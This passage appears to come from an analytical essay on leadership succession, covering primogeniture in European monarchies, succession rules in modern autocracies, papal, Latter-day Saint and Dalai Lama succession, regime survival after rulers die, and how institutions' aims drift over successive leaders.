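Kokkonen and Sundell tested Tullock's argument on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Some of these states practised primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits. In others an elite elected the king, usually from the royal family. A third group used agnatic seniority, under which the throne passes to the king's next-oldest brother before any of his sons. Kokkonen and Sundell counted a monarch as deposed if domestic enemies murdered him or forced him out, or if he died in a civil war.

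| | Eldest son | Election | Seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Share deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign | 21.6 years | 12.4 years | 9.1 years |
| Average age gap to successor | 22.3 years | 15.3 years | 9.6 years |

Primogeniture spread during centuries when other changes might also have made kings safer. Kokkonen and Sundell controlled for the date, parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state, and still found that kings under primogeniture had a 63 per cent lower yearly risk of deposition than elected kings. In a stricter test that compared each state only with itself under different succession rules, the risk was 66 per cent lower, though only 12 states changed their rule.

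Succession by seniority generally did worse than election, which suggests that an heir close to the ruler's age is more dangerous than no heir. Kings succeeded by brothers were also about four times as likely to have been deposed as kings succeeded by sons. That comparison probably exaggerates the danger from brothers, because anyone who overthrows a king has a reason to keep the king's son off the throne.

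The study cannot fully rule out that kings adopted primogeniture once they were already secure. It also counts a succession law only if at least one succession followed it and the new monarch survived his first year. This excludes laws that existed only on paper, but also laws that failed at the first attempt, so every rule may look safer than it was.

*Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* (2020) provides more direct evidence that successions themselves cause wars. It covers 28 states over 800 years and concentrates on monarchs who died naturally, to separate cause from effect. These deaths substantially raised the risk of civil war, but less so where the eldest son inherited.

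Primogeniture gave the throne to the eldest son whether or not he was fit to rule. According to *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, elections and inheritance by brothers had the advantage of producing adult kings who were readier for battle. Kokkonen and Sundell found that primogeniture made kings more likely to lose their thrones to foreign enemies for the first 200 to 300 years, and less likely after that. All 11 states that used only election or seniority had lost their independence by the end of the period, nine of them through conquest. Of the 19 that always used primogeniture, 10 survived, and foreign conquest ended only one, Mallorca. Kokkonen and Sundell call this evidence tentative, and with so few states, geography could explain much of the difference.

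Primogeniture also breaks down when there is no son. Charles II of Spain died childless in 1700, and the great powers of Europe fought over his throne for more than a decade.

The Ottoman Empire shows that a state can survive without solving the problem of succession. According to Sharman, it had no formal rule for choosing the next sultan for two centuries. The sultan sent his sons to govern provinces, and when he died they raced to the capital. The son who won over the court and the army took the throne and had his brothers killed. The dynasty still lasted for about 600 years.

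### Succession rules in modern autocracies

Most modern dictators cannot simply name their eldest son as successor. Anne Meng's *Autocratic Constitutions and Leadership Succession in Dictatorial Regimes*, presented at Moscow's New Economic School, found that hereditary successions were extremely rare worldwide from 1946 to 2015. Jason Brownlee's *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies* (2007) studied 258 autocrats who were not monarchs and found that elites accepted a ruler's son where no party had chosen a ruler before. Where the ruler had risen through a party, the next one usually did too.

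Constitutional succession rules seem to help, at least in Africa. Meng (2021), in *Winning the Game of Thrones*, found that autocracies there were more likely to have peaceful transitions if the constitution named the vice president as successor. Meng argues that a vice president's money and staff deter other factions from challenging the handover, and that naming someone without a power base achieves little. This is almost the opposite of Herz's advice. Herz would worry that the vice president might use those resources against the president, while Meng argues that anyone else who wants power has to defeat both of them.

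Meng's book on the same subject covers 46 countries in sub-Saharan Africa from independence to 2010. *Constraining Dictatorship*, a review of the book by Wescott (2021), reports that regimes lasted longer and had fewer coup attempts when they had succession rules and actually shared posts among the elite. Term limits mattered much less, because they set when a leader must go but not who comes next.

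Frantz and Stein (2017), in *Countering Coups*, also found that dictatorships with succession rules faced fewer coup attempts. They suggest that the rules make plots harder to organise, because some of the people a plotter needs would do better to wait their turn.

Sharman thinks these studies may have cause and effect the wrong way round. If only secure rulers can safely name a successor, countries with named successors will have fewer coups even if the naming does nothing. He used a machine-learning model to estimate the yearly risk of a coup in 103 countries, with about 2,400 observations in all. Autocracies were less likely to have a vice president when the risk was high. This is a working paper, and it relies on estimates of coup risk because nobody can observe that risk directly. Frantz and Stein had tried to address reverse causation with statistical methods meant to isolate differences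 in succession rules that coup risk did not cause. So succession rules seem likely to do some good, but simple comparisons probably overstate how much.

Mexico kept the heir's identity secret for as long as possible. From 1934 to 2000, each president chose his successor from the cabinet near the end of a six-year term, while pretending that three or four ministers were still being considered. Sharman counts 11 peaceful transfers under this system. The losers had little time to organise, and the winner had little reason to because he would soon take office anyway. In the earlier example, waiting is worth about 91 to an heir who is certain to take office in a year, more than twice the expected value of a coup.

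The system worked only because presidents left after six years. In China, Deng Xiaoping introduced term limits and retirement rules to prevent another Mao, and for a while the party planned its successions well in advance. *The autocrat's succession dilemma* (Taussig, 2018) describes how Xi Jinping broke with this practice by not indicating a successor at the start of his second term, a few months before the legislature abolished the presidential term limit.

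### Popes, apostles and lamas

The Catholic Church does not choose a pope's successor until he dies or resigns. Cardinals under the age of 80 then meet in a closed conclave and vote by secret ballot until one man has two-thirds of the votes. Nobody can build a following as the designated successor, and Catholics need to agree in advance only on who gets to vote. Pope Francis died on 21 April 2025. The conclave of 133 cardinals opened on 7 May and elected Robert Prevost, now Leo XIV, on the fourth ballot the next day, although few commentators had considered him a favourite.

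The church took centuries to make papal elections work. After Clement IV died in 1268, the cardinals argued for nearly three years, and the pope they finally chose ordered that future electors be shut in together and given less food the longer they took. An election settles the succession only if the electors accept the result, and in 1378 most of the cardinals who had elected Urban VI declared the vote invalid and elected someone else. The church had two rival popes, and later three, until a council ended the split in 1417. A pope can also influence the choice of his successor without naming anyone, because he appoints the cardinals. Francis had appointed about four-fifths of those who voted in 2025.

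By convention, the Latter-day Saints' longest-serving apostle becomes the church's president. This is a form of seniority, the succession rule that worked worst for European kings. Russell Nelson, the previous president, died in September 2025 at 101, and Dallin Oaks succeeded him the following month at 93. An apostle has no army, and his claim to the presidency rests on the same beliefs as the president's. He would therefore undermine himself by forcing the president out, even if he were extremely impatient, as the worked example implies an heir of 93 should be.

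The order of seniority was open to dispute at first. In 1875 Brigham Young moved two apostles down the list because each had once broken with the Quorum, which put John Taylor next in line. The rule's lasting weakness is that it selects very old men who serve for life. Ezra Taft Benson was too ill to take much part in running the church for several years before he died in 1994, and his counsellors did most of the work.

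Tibetan Buddhism has the most complete answer to the crown prince problem, because a Dalai Lama's heir is normally born after he dies. Senior monks search for a child to recognise as his reincarnation. But a child cannot govern, so regents rule until he grows up, and they may not want to give up power. Four Dalai Lamas in a row died between 1815 and 1875, none of them older than 21, and some historians suspect poison, though there is no proof. After the previous Dalai Lama died in 1933, regents governed Tibet until 1950. In 1947 one regent's government arrested the previous regent for plotting against him, and the prisoner died in custody.

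Each new Dalai Lama is a child recognised as the reincarnation of the last, so whoever controls the recognition controls the succession. On 2 July 2025, days before he turned ninety, the current Dalai Lama confirmed that the institution would continue after him and said that only the Gaden Phodrang Trust, which his office founded, could recognise his reincarnation. China's foreign ministry replied that the choice requires the central government's approval and a draw of lots from a golden urn, a procedure a Chinese emperor introduced in the 1790s.

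The two sides have already clashed over the Panchen Lama, a senior figure who traditionally helps to recognise the Dalai Lama. In May 1995 the Dalai Lama recognised a six-year-old boy, Gedhun Choekyi Nyima. The Chinese authorities took the boy away within days, and he has not appeared in public since. That November the authorities used the urn to select a different child. The Dalai Lama's own succession will probably produce two claimants, one whom most Tibetans in exile accept and another whom the Chinese state backs.

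## What happens to regimes when rulers die in office

Political scientists have studied whether a dictator's death in office leads to instability since at least 1985, when Betts and Huntington published *Dead Dictators and Rioting Mobs*. In *When Dictators Die*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016) conclude that most changes of leader create an opportunity for regime change, but that a death in office does not. This may seem surprising, since successions so often lead to plots and wars.

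They studied all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. By "regime" they mean the group in power and the rules it governs by, so a regime can outlast any one ruler. They summarise the results in Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*:

| | Ruler died in office | Ruler left another way |
|---|---|---|
| Regime intact the following year | 87% | 43% |
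| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year the ruler left | 6% | 32% |
| Ruler's average time in power | 16 years | 7 years |

Even when a regime did fall after its ruler died, another autocracy replaced it 70 per cent of the time. Together, these figures imply that only about 4 per cent of the deaths, or three of 79, led to democracy by the following year. When rulers left office in other ways, the figure is about 26 per cent.

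### Other estimates

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz also give a survival rate of 92 per cent in Madan's copy of *Death of a dictator never ushers in democracy*. They seem to have written this article in 2015, before they published the study, since it gives Robert Mugabe's age as 91. The article covers 1946 to 2014 and reports only that the regime "persists", without a time limit. Like the study, it counts 79 deaths, but the two lists must differ because the article includes Hugo Chávez of Venezuela, who died in 2013. The two rates differ by only four regimes, since 87 per cent of 79 is 69 and 92 per cent is 73. The lower rate is more useful because it applies to a definite period.

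Re: Russia (2023) gives a survival rate of 89 per cent for regimes since the end of the Cold War. Democracy Digest's *Russia's coming post-Putin power struggle* cites the political scientist Brian Taylor as saying that 56 per cent of regimes experience regime change within five years of a ruler's death, compared with 24 per cent in Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's data. It is unclear whether he means all autocracies or only personalist ones, in which one person, not a party, army or royal family, holds the decisive power. A gap this large probably reflects a different choice of cases or a different definition of regime change.

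The definition matters because one autocracy often replaces another. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) built a data set of the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010, and recorded when each one ended, whether or not the country became democratic. Changes from one autocracy to another make up about half of the regime changes, so a researcher who looked only for new democracies would miss them.

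### Why the elite closes ranks

A ruler's natural death, unlike a coup or revolt, can happen when nobody is trying to remove him. The generals and ministers around a dying ruler have usually chosen to support him, and they could lose their positions if the regime fell. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz argue that this gives them a strong reason to agree on a successor.

Islam Karimov, who had led Uzbekistan since independence in 1991, died in September 2016. Under the constitution, the chairman of the Senate should have taken over, but power passed to the prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev. Two months later, the political system was still intact. Succession rules can help a regime avoid a power struggle, but Uzbekistan's elite avoided one without following them.

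A ruling party makes agreement easier because it gives leading members a place to bargain and ambitious people a reason to wait for promotion. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz credit ruling parties with holding Syria's regime together after Hafez al-Assad died in 2000 and Ethiopia's after Meles Zenawi died in 2012, although both men had personally held a great deal of power.

A long-serving ruler also tends to leave his opponents weak. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) looked at autocrats who had left office since the Cold War by any route, including death. Democracy followed in 24 per cent of cases when the ruler had governed for 20 years or more, and in 48 per cent when he had governed for less. They suggest that long-serving rulers stay in power partly by weakening institutions and sidelining competent officials, which leaves little for a democracy to build on.

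### The selection problem

None of this shows that a ruler's death makes his regime more stable. A ruler who dies in office has survived every coup and revolt against him, and by then most weaker regimes have lost their rulers in other ways. The rulers who died in office had been in power more than twice as long as the others. The 87 and 43 per cent figures therefore compare strong regimes with weaker ones, and would probably differ even if death had no effect.

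In some of the other exits, the ruler and the regime fell together, as when a revolution drove the Shah out of Iran in 1979. Michigan State University's *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016) confirms that the comparison group includes coups, civil wars and foreign interventions. The difference in coup rates is even less surprising, since some rulers in that group lost power in a coup.

The fates of the ageing rulers in the 2015 article illustrate the selection problem. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz named six: José Eduardo dos Santos of Angola, Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan, Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe, Abdelaziz Bouteflika of Algeria, Omar al-Bashir of Sudan and Paul Biya of Cameroon. Eleven years later, none has died in office. Biya is still president, dos Santos and Nazarbayev stepped down, and the army forced out Mugabe, Bouteflika and Bashir, the last two after mass protests. A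 future study of deaths in office would leave out all five who have left power.

It would be better to compare the year after a ruler's death with an ordinary year in which the ruler stays alive. Geddes and colleagues' data set, which has about 4,600 yearly observations of 280 regimes, allows a rough version of this comparison. Some of those regimes had not ended by 2010, but even if all of them had, there would be only one breakdown for every 16 observations, or about 6 per cent a year. By contrast, 13 per cent of the regimes whose ruler died had ended by the following year.

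If Kendall-Taylor and Frantz counted "the following year" as the 12 months after the death, the regime's risk of failing would be at least double the normal rate. If their count ran to almost two years, the risk would be close to normal. Either way, there is no sign that a death makes a regime safer, even though these regimes should already have been unusually secure. Between the first and fifth years after the death, they failed at a rate of only about 3 per cent a year. The most natural explanation is that a ruler's death is a dangerous moment which a strong regime usually survives. This fits the evidence from European monarchies, where a king's natural death raised the risk of civil war.

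### When a death does bring down the regime

Concentrating power in one ruler makes a regime more likely to collapse when that ruler dies. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that 22 per cent of highly personalised dictatorships, those without a strong party or military, collapsed when the leader died, compared with 6 per cent of dictatorships with stronger institutions. But the overall rate of 13 per cent represents only about ten collapses, so classifying a few cases differently could change both figures considerably.

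Guinea shows how little a weak ruling party can do to protect a regime when its ruler dies. Its first president, Sékou Touré, ruled through a party that filled the National Assembly and held regular elections. In March 1984 he died during emergency heart surgery in the United States, and the army seized power within days. The new rulers disbanded the party, dissolved the assembly and abolished the constitution. The coup's leader, Lansana Conté, ruled until he died in December 2008, and another group of officers took over within hours.

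Kendall-Taylor and Frantz also found a higher risk where there had recently been protests or coups. People who have organised a protest know whom to call and what works, and can protest again if they dislike the new leader. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz think earlier unrest probably contributed to the trouble in Guinea after Conté died and in Gabon after Omar Bongo died in 2009. Past unrest may also be a sign of deeper problems that would have threatened the regime even if the ruler had lived.

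### Why one year is a weak test

A regime can survive its ruler's death by a year, or even five, and still collapse because of the succession. Félix Houphouët-Boigny, who had led Ivory Coast since independence, died in December 1993. His successor, Henri Konan Bédié, strengthened his position by promoting a narrow idea of who counted as Ivorian, which set people in the south against those in the north and the children of immigrants. The army overthrew Bédié in December 1999, six years after the succession, and civil war broke out in 2002. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz trace the war back to Houphouët-Boigny's death.

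A longer test gives other causes more time to intervene. Josip Broz Tito of Yugoslavia died in 1980, and a collective presidency took over. The ruling party broke up ten years later, and the country broke up in 1991. Tito might have held it together for longer, but by then Yugoslavia had also been through a debt crisis, and communism had collapsed in the rest of eastern Europe. It is hard to say how much the succession contributed to the breakup.

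A regime may also survive with a less capable leader. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz wrote in 2022 that many successors of personalist rulers seem less skilled at establishing control, citing the unrest in Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro, who took over from Chávez. They acknowledged that there were too few cases to be sure.

A surviving regime may also drop its old policies, as China's did after Mao. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Does Decapitation Work for Regime Change?* makes the same point about Stalin's death in 1953. The Communist Party stayed in power, but within three years Nikita Khrushchev had denounced Stalin. The change went much further in Spain. Francisco Franco had chosen Prince Juan Carlos to succeed him as head of state, and he died in November 1975. A year later Franco's own parliament voted for political reform, and Spain held a free election in June 1977.

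The risk to a regime adds up over many successions. If each ruler's death carried the 13 per cent risk of collapse in Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's data, only about half of regimes would survive five deaths, or about 80 years at an average of 16 years per ruler. The calculation overstates the effect of death, because some of those regimes would have fallen anyway.

### Rulers who are killed

Assassinations provide better evidence of what losing a ruler does. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) compared successful and failed attempts on world leaders from 1875 to 2004. Like Johnston's study of armed groups, it relied on the luck involved in whether an attempt succeeds. It found that, on average, successful assassinations of autocrats led to sustained moves towards democracy.

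This result does not contradict Kendall-Taylor and Frantz. Suppose, for illustration, that democracy followed 5 per cent of failed assassination attempts and 15 per cent of successful ones. Success would then triple the chance of democracy, but 85 per cent of successful attempts would still not lead to it. The two studies also concern different kinds of ruler. An assassin may kill a ruler who has only just taken power, while most rulers who die naturally have had years to surround themselves with loyal people. A ruler who survives an attempt may also crack down on his opponents, in which case part of the difference would arise because failed attempts make democracy less likely.

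US and Israeli air strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026, after he had held power for almost 37 years. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The supreme leader is dead. How succession works in Iran* (2026), a temporary council that included the president and the head of the judiciary took over the next day, as the constitution required. The Assembly of Experts, a body of 88 clerics, was responsible for choosing a permanent successor.

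On 8 March the assembly chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba, a 56-year-old cleric who had never held government office. The choice was risky because the republic was founded by overthrowing a monarchy, and even some of its supporters might object to a son succeeding his father. According to an analysis published by the Mexican university UDLAP, the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, reportedly pressed the assembly into a quick online vote to project continuity. The Guards also had large economic interests to protect.

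The Islamic Republic was still in power nine months after the strikes, although many observers had expected worse. The Independent's *With Ayatollah Khamenei dead* (2026), published the day after the strikes, predicted that the regime would struggle to hold together. Bocconi University's *Decapitation Without Collapse* argues that the regime, though authoritarian, never centred on a single individual, unlike Saddam Hussein's Iraq or Muammar Gaddafi's Libya. This fits the finding that regimes with stronger institutions are more likely to survive a ruler's natural death. The war may also have helped, because officials who challenged the succession would have risked looking like allies of the enemy.

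It is less clear who now holds power. Mojtaba Khamenei has not appeared in public since his appointment. *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026) reports that he missed his father's main funeral ceremonies in July and did not send a written message. *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?* (ABP Live, 2026) adds that the president, Masoud Pezeshkian, has spoken of difficulties communicating with him. Iranian officials cite security concerns and insist that he is in charge. According to Outlook India's *Who Runs Iran As Mojtaba Khamenei Continues To Rule From The Shadows?*, Iran had not announced any use of the constitutional procedure for replacing a leader who cannot do the job.

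Reinhard Schulze, a scholar of Islam, thinks that about six men, led by the commanders of the Guards, make Iran's important decisions and use the supreme leader's religious authority to justify them. Digi24's *Cine conduce cu adevărat Iranul?* (2026) reports that he presents this as an assessment of informal power, not a proven fact. If he is right, the office of supreme leader has survived but much of its power has passed to the Guards, and it would be hard to judge whether this is still the same regime.

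Iran's first supreme leader, Ruhollah Khomeini, died naturally under the same system in June 1989. The Assembly of Experts chose Ali Khamenei the next day, and he ruled for more than three times as long as Khomeini had. The system has survived both kinds of death, but only Khomeini's is among the cases that Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied, and nine months is too short a time to judge the effects of Khamenei's. Experts interviewed for the South China Morning Post's *Will Iran collapse without Khamenei or can its regime endure?* (2026) expected stability at first, but warned that deeper strains could appear once the shock had passed.

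### Cameroon's empty vice-presidency

Cameroon may soon be a test case for a ruler's natural death in office. Paul Biya is 93, and on 6 November 2026 he completed 44 years as president. In April the country restored the vice presidency, which it had abolished in 1972. The president can appoint and dismiss the vice president at will, and the vice president has only the powers the president delegates, according to Africanews' *Fake news roils Cameroon after controversial reintroduction of vice presidential post* (2026). If Biya died, the vice president would serve the rest of Biya's seven-year term.

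Within days of the change, false reports circulated that Biya had given the job to his son Franck. He had appointed nobody, and the post was still empty in November. A source in the presidency told Radio France Internationale, in a report carried by allAfrica's *Cameroun* (2026), that Biya was well aware of the battles between clans around him. By leaving the post empty, Biya avoids having an heir apparent, but he also leaves the succession unsettled. According to The Rio Times' *Cameroon Succession Rules* (2026), lawyers disagree about what would happen if the presidency fell vacant now.

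Cameroon has both of the warning signs that Kendall-Taylor and Frantz identified. Biya has kept control of the succession to himself, and his re-election in 2025 set off protests in which at least four people died. But he also has a long-established ruling party whose leaders would have a great deal to lose from a fight. Even if Cameroon counts as a highly personalised dictatorship, 78 per cent of such regimes survived the leader's death. Biya's opponents may be right to expect a struggle over who replaces him, but leaders' natural deaths since 1946 have seldom brought down a regime, and have led to democracy even less often.

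## How an institution's aims change as its people are replaced

After Stalin and Mao died, their parties stayed in power and soon adopted policies that neither man would have accepted. Gradual change in an institution's aims is called value drift. Even an institution that preserves its knowledge, avoids succession fights and always picks competent leaders can end up doing something its founder never wanted.

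### Why successors want different things

A founder choosing a successor can see how able the candidates are, but has to guess what they want. Those who privately disagree with the founder have good reason to hide it until they have the job. In 1969 Juan Carlos swore loyalty to the principles of Franco's movement, and within a decade he had helped turn Spain into a democracy. Sincere successors may also move away from the founder's aims, because the founder's decisions are easier to learn than the reasons for them.

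An institution can also lose its original purpose when conditions change. Franklin Roosevelt founded a charity in 1938 to fight polio. An effective vaccine arrived in 1955, and three years later the charity turned to birth defects, which it still works on as the March of Dimes. Basil O'Connor had been the charity's president from the start, so its aims changed without a change of leader.

Founders often write their aims down to prevent drift, but somebody has to interpret the text. Francis of Assisi wanted the friars of his order to own nothing and never handle money. Shortly before he died in 1226, he dictated a testament telling them to follow the order's rule without adding explanations. The friars could not agree whether the testament was binding, so in 1230 they asked Pope Gregory IX. Gregory had been a friend of Francis and said he knew what Francis had intended. He ruled that the testament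 did not bind them, and he let them use intermediaries to receive and spend money on their behalf.

The rule survived and later led some friars back towards poverty. Several groups broke away to follow it more strictly, including the Capuchins in the 1520s, three centuries after Francis wrote it. A text can't stop people from drifting away from its aims, but later generations can return to it.

### How small losses add up

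Suppose each handover keeps 90 per cent of what remains of the founder's aims. About 35 per cent (0.9^10) is left after ten handovers, and 0.5 per cent after 50. If each handover keeps 99 per cent instead, about 90 per cent is left after ten and 61 per cent after 50. Small improvements in accuracy therefore make a large difference over long periods, which is one reason the prospect of storing an AI system's aims exactly matters so much.

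The number of handovers also matters. If each handover preserves 90 per cent of the previous leader's aims, an institution whose leaders serve for 25 years has four handovers in a century and keeps about 66 per cent of its founder's aims. One whose leaders serve for five years has 20 handovers and keeps about 12 per cent.

This model assumes that leaders never correct drift by going back to a founding text. Suppose instead that after each handover the new leaders reread the text and restore a fifth of everything lost so far. The share that survives ten handovers is then about 72 per cent, compared with 35 per cent without correction, and over further handovers it levels off at about 71 per cent instead of falling towards zero. Even weak correction can stop drift from accumulating, provided it keeps happening and the leaders still understand the text roughly as the founder did.

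Deliberate reform has the opposite effect. After several handovers in which little changed, a leader like Deng Xiaoping may discard half of the founder's programme in a few years. The model also weights all aims equally and allows them only to be lost, whereas institutions add new aims, and a founder might care far more about one commitment than about all the others together.

### Measuring what a new leader changes

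Nobody has measured what share of a founder's aims survives a typical handover. The closest evidence on states is about economic growth, and the best-known study is Jones and Olken's, on leaders who died in office. It covers 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 105 died in office, not counting those killed during coups. Jones and Olken excluded 28 assassinations, because the troubles that lead to an assassination might also affect the economy. They also excluded 20 natural or accidental deaths because growth figures were missing or another leader of the same country had died shortly before, which left 57 natural or accidental deaths.

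For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. Because growth always fluctuates, they then checked whether these changes were larger than usual for the country. The variance of the changes, a measure of their spread, was 31 per cent greater than chance alone would produce.

The size of the leaders' effect follows from that excess. A difference of one standard deviation in leader quality changes growth by *σ*√((*J* − 1)/*T*), where *σ* is the typical yearly fluctuation in growth (6 percentage points), *T* is the number of years in each average (5), and *J* is the actual variance divided by the variance expected from chance (1.31). This gives about 1.5 percentage points a year. An economy that grew 1.5 points faster for ten years would end up roughly 16 per cent larger.

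This estimate assumes that a new leader is no more like the previous one than a leader picked at random. If the quality of successive leaders had a correlation of 0.5, the same data would imply an effect of about 2.1 points. The study can detect drift only where successors differ, so a regime that always replaced its leader with a near-copy would show no change in growth, however powerful its leaders were.

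The result is fairly strong but not overwhelming. If leaders made no difference, changes this large would arise about 6 per cent of the time according to one test, and about 2 per cent according to another that makes fewer assumptions about how growth behaves. When Jones and Olken repeated the analysis as if each leader had died five or six years earlier, they found no effect.

On average, growth neither rose nor fell after a leader died, so successors differed from their predecessors but were not typically better or worse. Growth rose by an average of 0.4 points after autocrats died and fell by 0.5 points after democratic leaders died, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

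The 29 deaths in autocracies implied an effect of about 2.1 points per standard deviation of leader quality, while the 22 deaths in democracies had no detectable effect. Among the autocracies, the effect was strong in nine cases without political parties and undetectable in 15 cases with them. A ruling party might restrain a new leader or choose someone similar to the last one. Either would reduce drift, but the data cannot show which explanation is right, and the groups are very small.

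Mozambique's government changed course sharply after Samora Machel, who had established a one-party communist state, died in a plane crash in 1986. Under his successor, Joaquim Chissano, the country moved towards free markets, multi-party elections and peace with the rebels. Machel's party, Frelimo, carried out these changes and stayed in power. Growth averaged minus 7.7 per cent a year under Machel and 2.4 per cent after his death. But Machel had already taken Mozambique into the International Monetary Fund in 1984, so some of the change might have come even if he had lived.

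Across all the cases, the evidence that policy changed is less consistent than the evidence on growth. Jones and Olken found that inflation changed after autocrats died, but found no convincing change in government spending, trade or armed conflict.

### Doubts about the growth results

The difference between autocracies and democracies depends on which growth figures a researcher uses. Jones and Olken used the Penn World Table, a standard source for comparing national economies. In *Is Newer Better?*, Johnson, Larson and colleagues (2009) compared the version Jones and Olken used with the next one and found large differences. Equatorial Guinea, for instance, went from the slowest-growing of 40 African countries since 1975 to the second fastest.

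When Johnson and colleagues repeated the study of leaders' deaths with the newer figures, they still found an overall effect in the main comparison, but it was weaker when they skipped the first year or two after the death. The effect in autocracies was no longer statistically significant, and one appeared in democracies. This reversal shows that a comparison of 29 deaths with 22 is weak evidence. It does not show that democratic leaders matter more, because Johnson and colleagues do not claim that the newer figures are more accurate.

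The economists William Easterly and Steven Pennings studied the same question using data on leaders in general, not only those who died in office. In a 2017 draft, *Shrinking dictators*, they found that leaders' effects varied about as much in democracies as in autocracies with one data set, and less in democracies with another. They also pointed out that 22 deaths might be too few to reveal an effect in democracies.

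A later version, *Leader Value Added* (2020), examined which individual leaders could be shown to have helped or harmed growth. It used a method designed to judge schoolteachers by their pupils' test scores while allowing for luck. The allowance has to be large for national leaders, because each leader's record is a few years of noisy growth figures. In the paper's simulations, judging leaders by average growth during their time in office produced errors more than twice as large as assuming that every leader was equally good.

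Easterly and Pennings could distinguish a leader's effect on economic growth from zero for only around 45 of about 650 leaders who had served at least three years. The leader with the clearest negative effect was Raoul Cédras, whose overthrow of Haiti's elected president led other countries to impose sanctions. The harm came partly from those sanctions, so even a clear effect on growth may be weak evidence of a leader's economic aims.

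This version does find, as Jones and Olken did, that leaders' quality varies more in autocracies. But growth there also fluctuates more for other reasons, so the effect of any one autocrat is harder to see. The published article, *Leader value added* (2025), concludes that autocrats are not much more likely than democratic leaders to stand out as good or bad for growth. So the challenge is now much more about whether anyone can tell which leaders matter than about whether leaders matter at all.

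Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, used a different method from Jones and Olken but reached almost the same overall estimate, an effect of about 1.5 points. They measured how well the identity of a country's leader explained its growth, then shuffled the order of each country's leaders 1,000 times and measured again. The real order explained growth better than all but three of the shuffled ones. They found strong evidence of an effect in countries that had changed between autocracy and democracy, some evidence in countries that had always been autocracies, and little in those that had always been democracies.

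Berry and Fowler suggest that democracies may pick leaders of more consistent quality, in which case replacing even a powerful leader would change little. They also found that US state governors affect public finances and crime but not overall prosperity. Elected leaders may therefore change what a government does without measurably affecting economic growth, and studies of growth would miss those changes.

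### Succession and ideology in communist states

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession mattered much more in the history of the most repressive states. In *The totalitarian threat*, he points out that governments such as those of Stalin and Mao needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power. Most of it was meant to turn ordinary people into willing servants of the state. A later ruler could therefore give up that goal and still keep control.

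Caplan argues that succession was the main source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China. Neither state lost its founding ideology to an invasion or a popular revolt. Stalin and Mao could each hold their party to an extreme programme until they died, but neither could guarantee that their successors would believe in it as strongly.

The timing supports him, since each party changed course within three years of its old ruler's death. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, after three elderly Soviet leaders died in under two and a half years.

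Other cases fit less well. Founders sometimes reverse themselves, as Lenin did when he allowed private trade again in 1921 and Mao did when he welcomed Richard Nixon to Beijing in 1972. North Korea has had two successions without much loosening. Leonid Brezhnev, who replaced Khrushchev in 1964, halted much of the criticism of Stalin. Succession seems to make ideological change easier, but the change can be toward reform or away from it. The reformers were also responding to problems such as poor harvests and slow growth, which might eventually have forced an ageing Stalin or Mao to change course.

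The Diplomat's *Elite Power Struggles After Stalin and Mao* (2022), which draws on a book about those struggles, reports that policy disagreements did not decide who won. If so, the Soviet and Chinese parties did not choose Khrushchev and Deng because they wanted reform. A rival with better connections might have won and pursued different policies.

The same article partly supports Caplan, however. According to The Diplomat, officials in these systems compete mainly with one another and try to persuade the leader to change course rather than force him to. A new policy therefore depends on changing the leader's mind while he is alive and on who replaces him after he dies.

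### Endowments that could not adapt

Some founders leave money and try to control how later generations spend it. In Islamic law, the owner of a building or land could turn it into a waqf, an endowment meant to support a purpose forever. In a deed, the founder named the purpose, set out how to spend the income and specified who would manage the endowment. Waqfs paid for mosques, schools, hospitals, fountains and inns across the Middle East.

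The economist Timur Kuran, in *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law* (2001), explains that many wealthy people founded waqfs, or Islamic charitable endowments, to protect their property. Rulers could confiscate private property fairly easily but were reluctant to seize what people regarded as sacred. A founder could also appoint himself or a relative as manager and draw a salary. In return for this security, he accepted that the property would stay committed to the purpose he had chosen.

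Kuran argues that the arrangement worked less well as conditions changed. A manager had to follow the deed, even in circumstances the founder could not have foreseen. An inn might keep its income long after merchants had moved to another route, while a growing town nearby had no money for a water supply. Small waqfs generally could not pool their funds to build something larger. European cities and universities, by contrast, were often corporations that could rewrite their own rules. In Kuran's view, the waqf's rigidity helps explain why the Middle East was slow to develop modern public services.

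Waqfs were less rigid than their deeds suggest. Some founders let their managers make changes, and judges could approve the exchange of one property for another. Managers also broke the rules, sometimes to keep a useful service going and sometimes to enrich themselves. It is hard to say how much of the region's slow development was due to waqfs rather than to its rulers, wars and trade.

A fixed purpose can also serve people well if the need for it lasts. In the 1550s Hurrem Sultan, wife of the Ottoman sultan Suleiman, endowed a soup kitchen in Jerusalem with the income from villages, shops and mills. The kitchen still serves meals to the poor, probably because hunger has outlasted most of the needs that founders tried to meet.

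### The Ford Foundation

The founders of the Ford Foundation, by contrast, left their successors almost completely free. Edsel Ford, the son of the carmaker Henry Ford, set it up in 1936 with $25,000 for scientific, educational and charitable purposes. After Edsel died in 1943 and Henry in 1947, the foundation received most of the Ford Motor Company's shares, all of them nonvoting. This let the family keep control of the company without paying an enormous inheritance tax, and made the foundation one of the richest in the world.

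Edsel's son, Henry Ford II, then commissioned a study of what the foundation should do. The report, completed in 1949, recommended working for peace, democracy, economic stability, education and a better understanding of human behaviour. The foundation hired professional staff, sold its Ford shares and by the 1960s was supporting civil rights groups and public interest lawyers.

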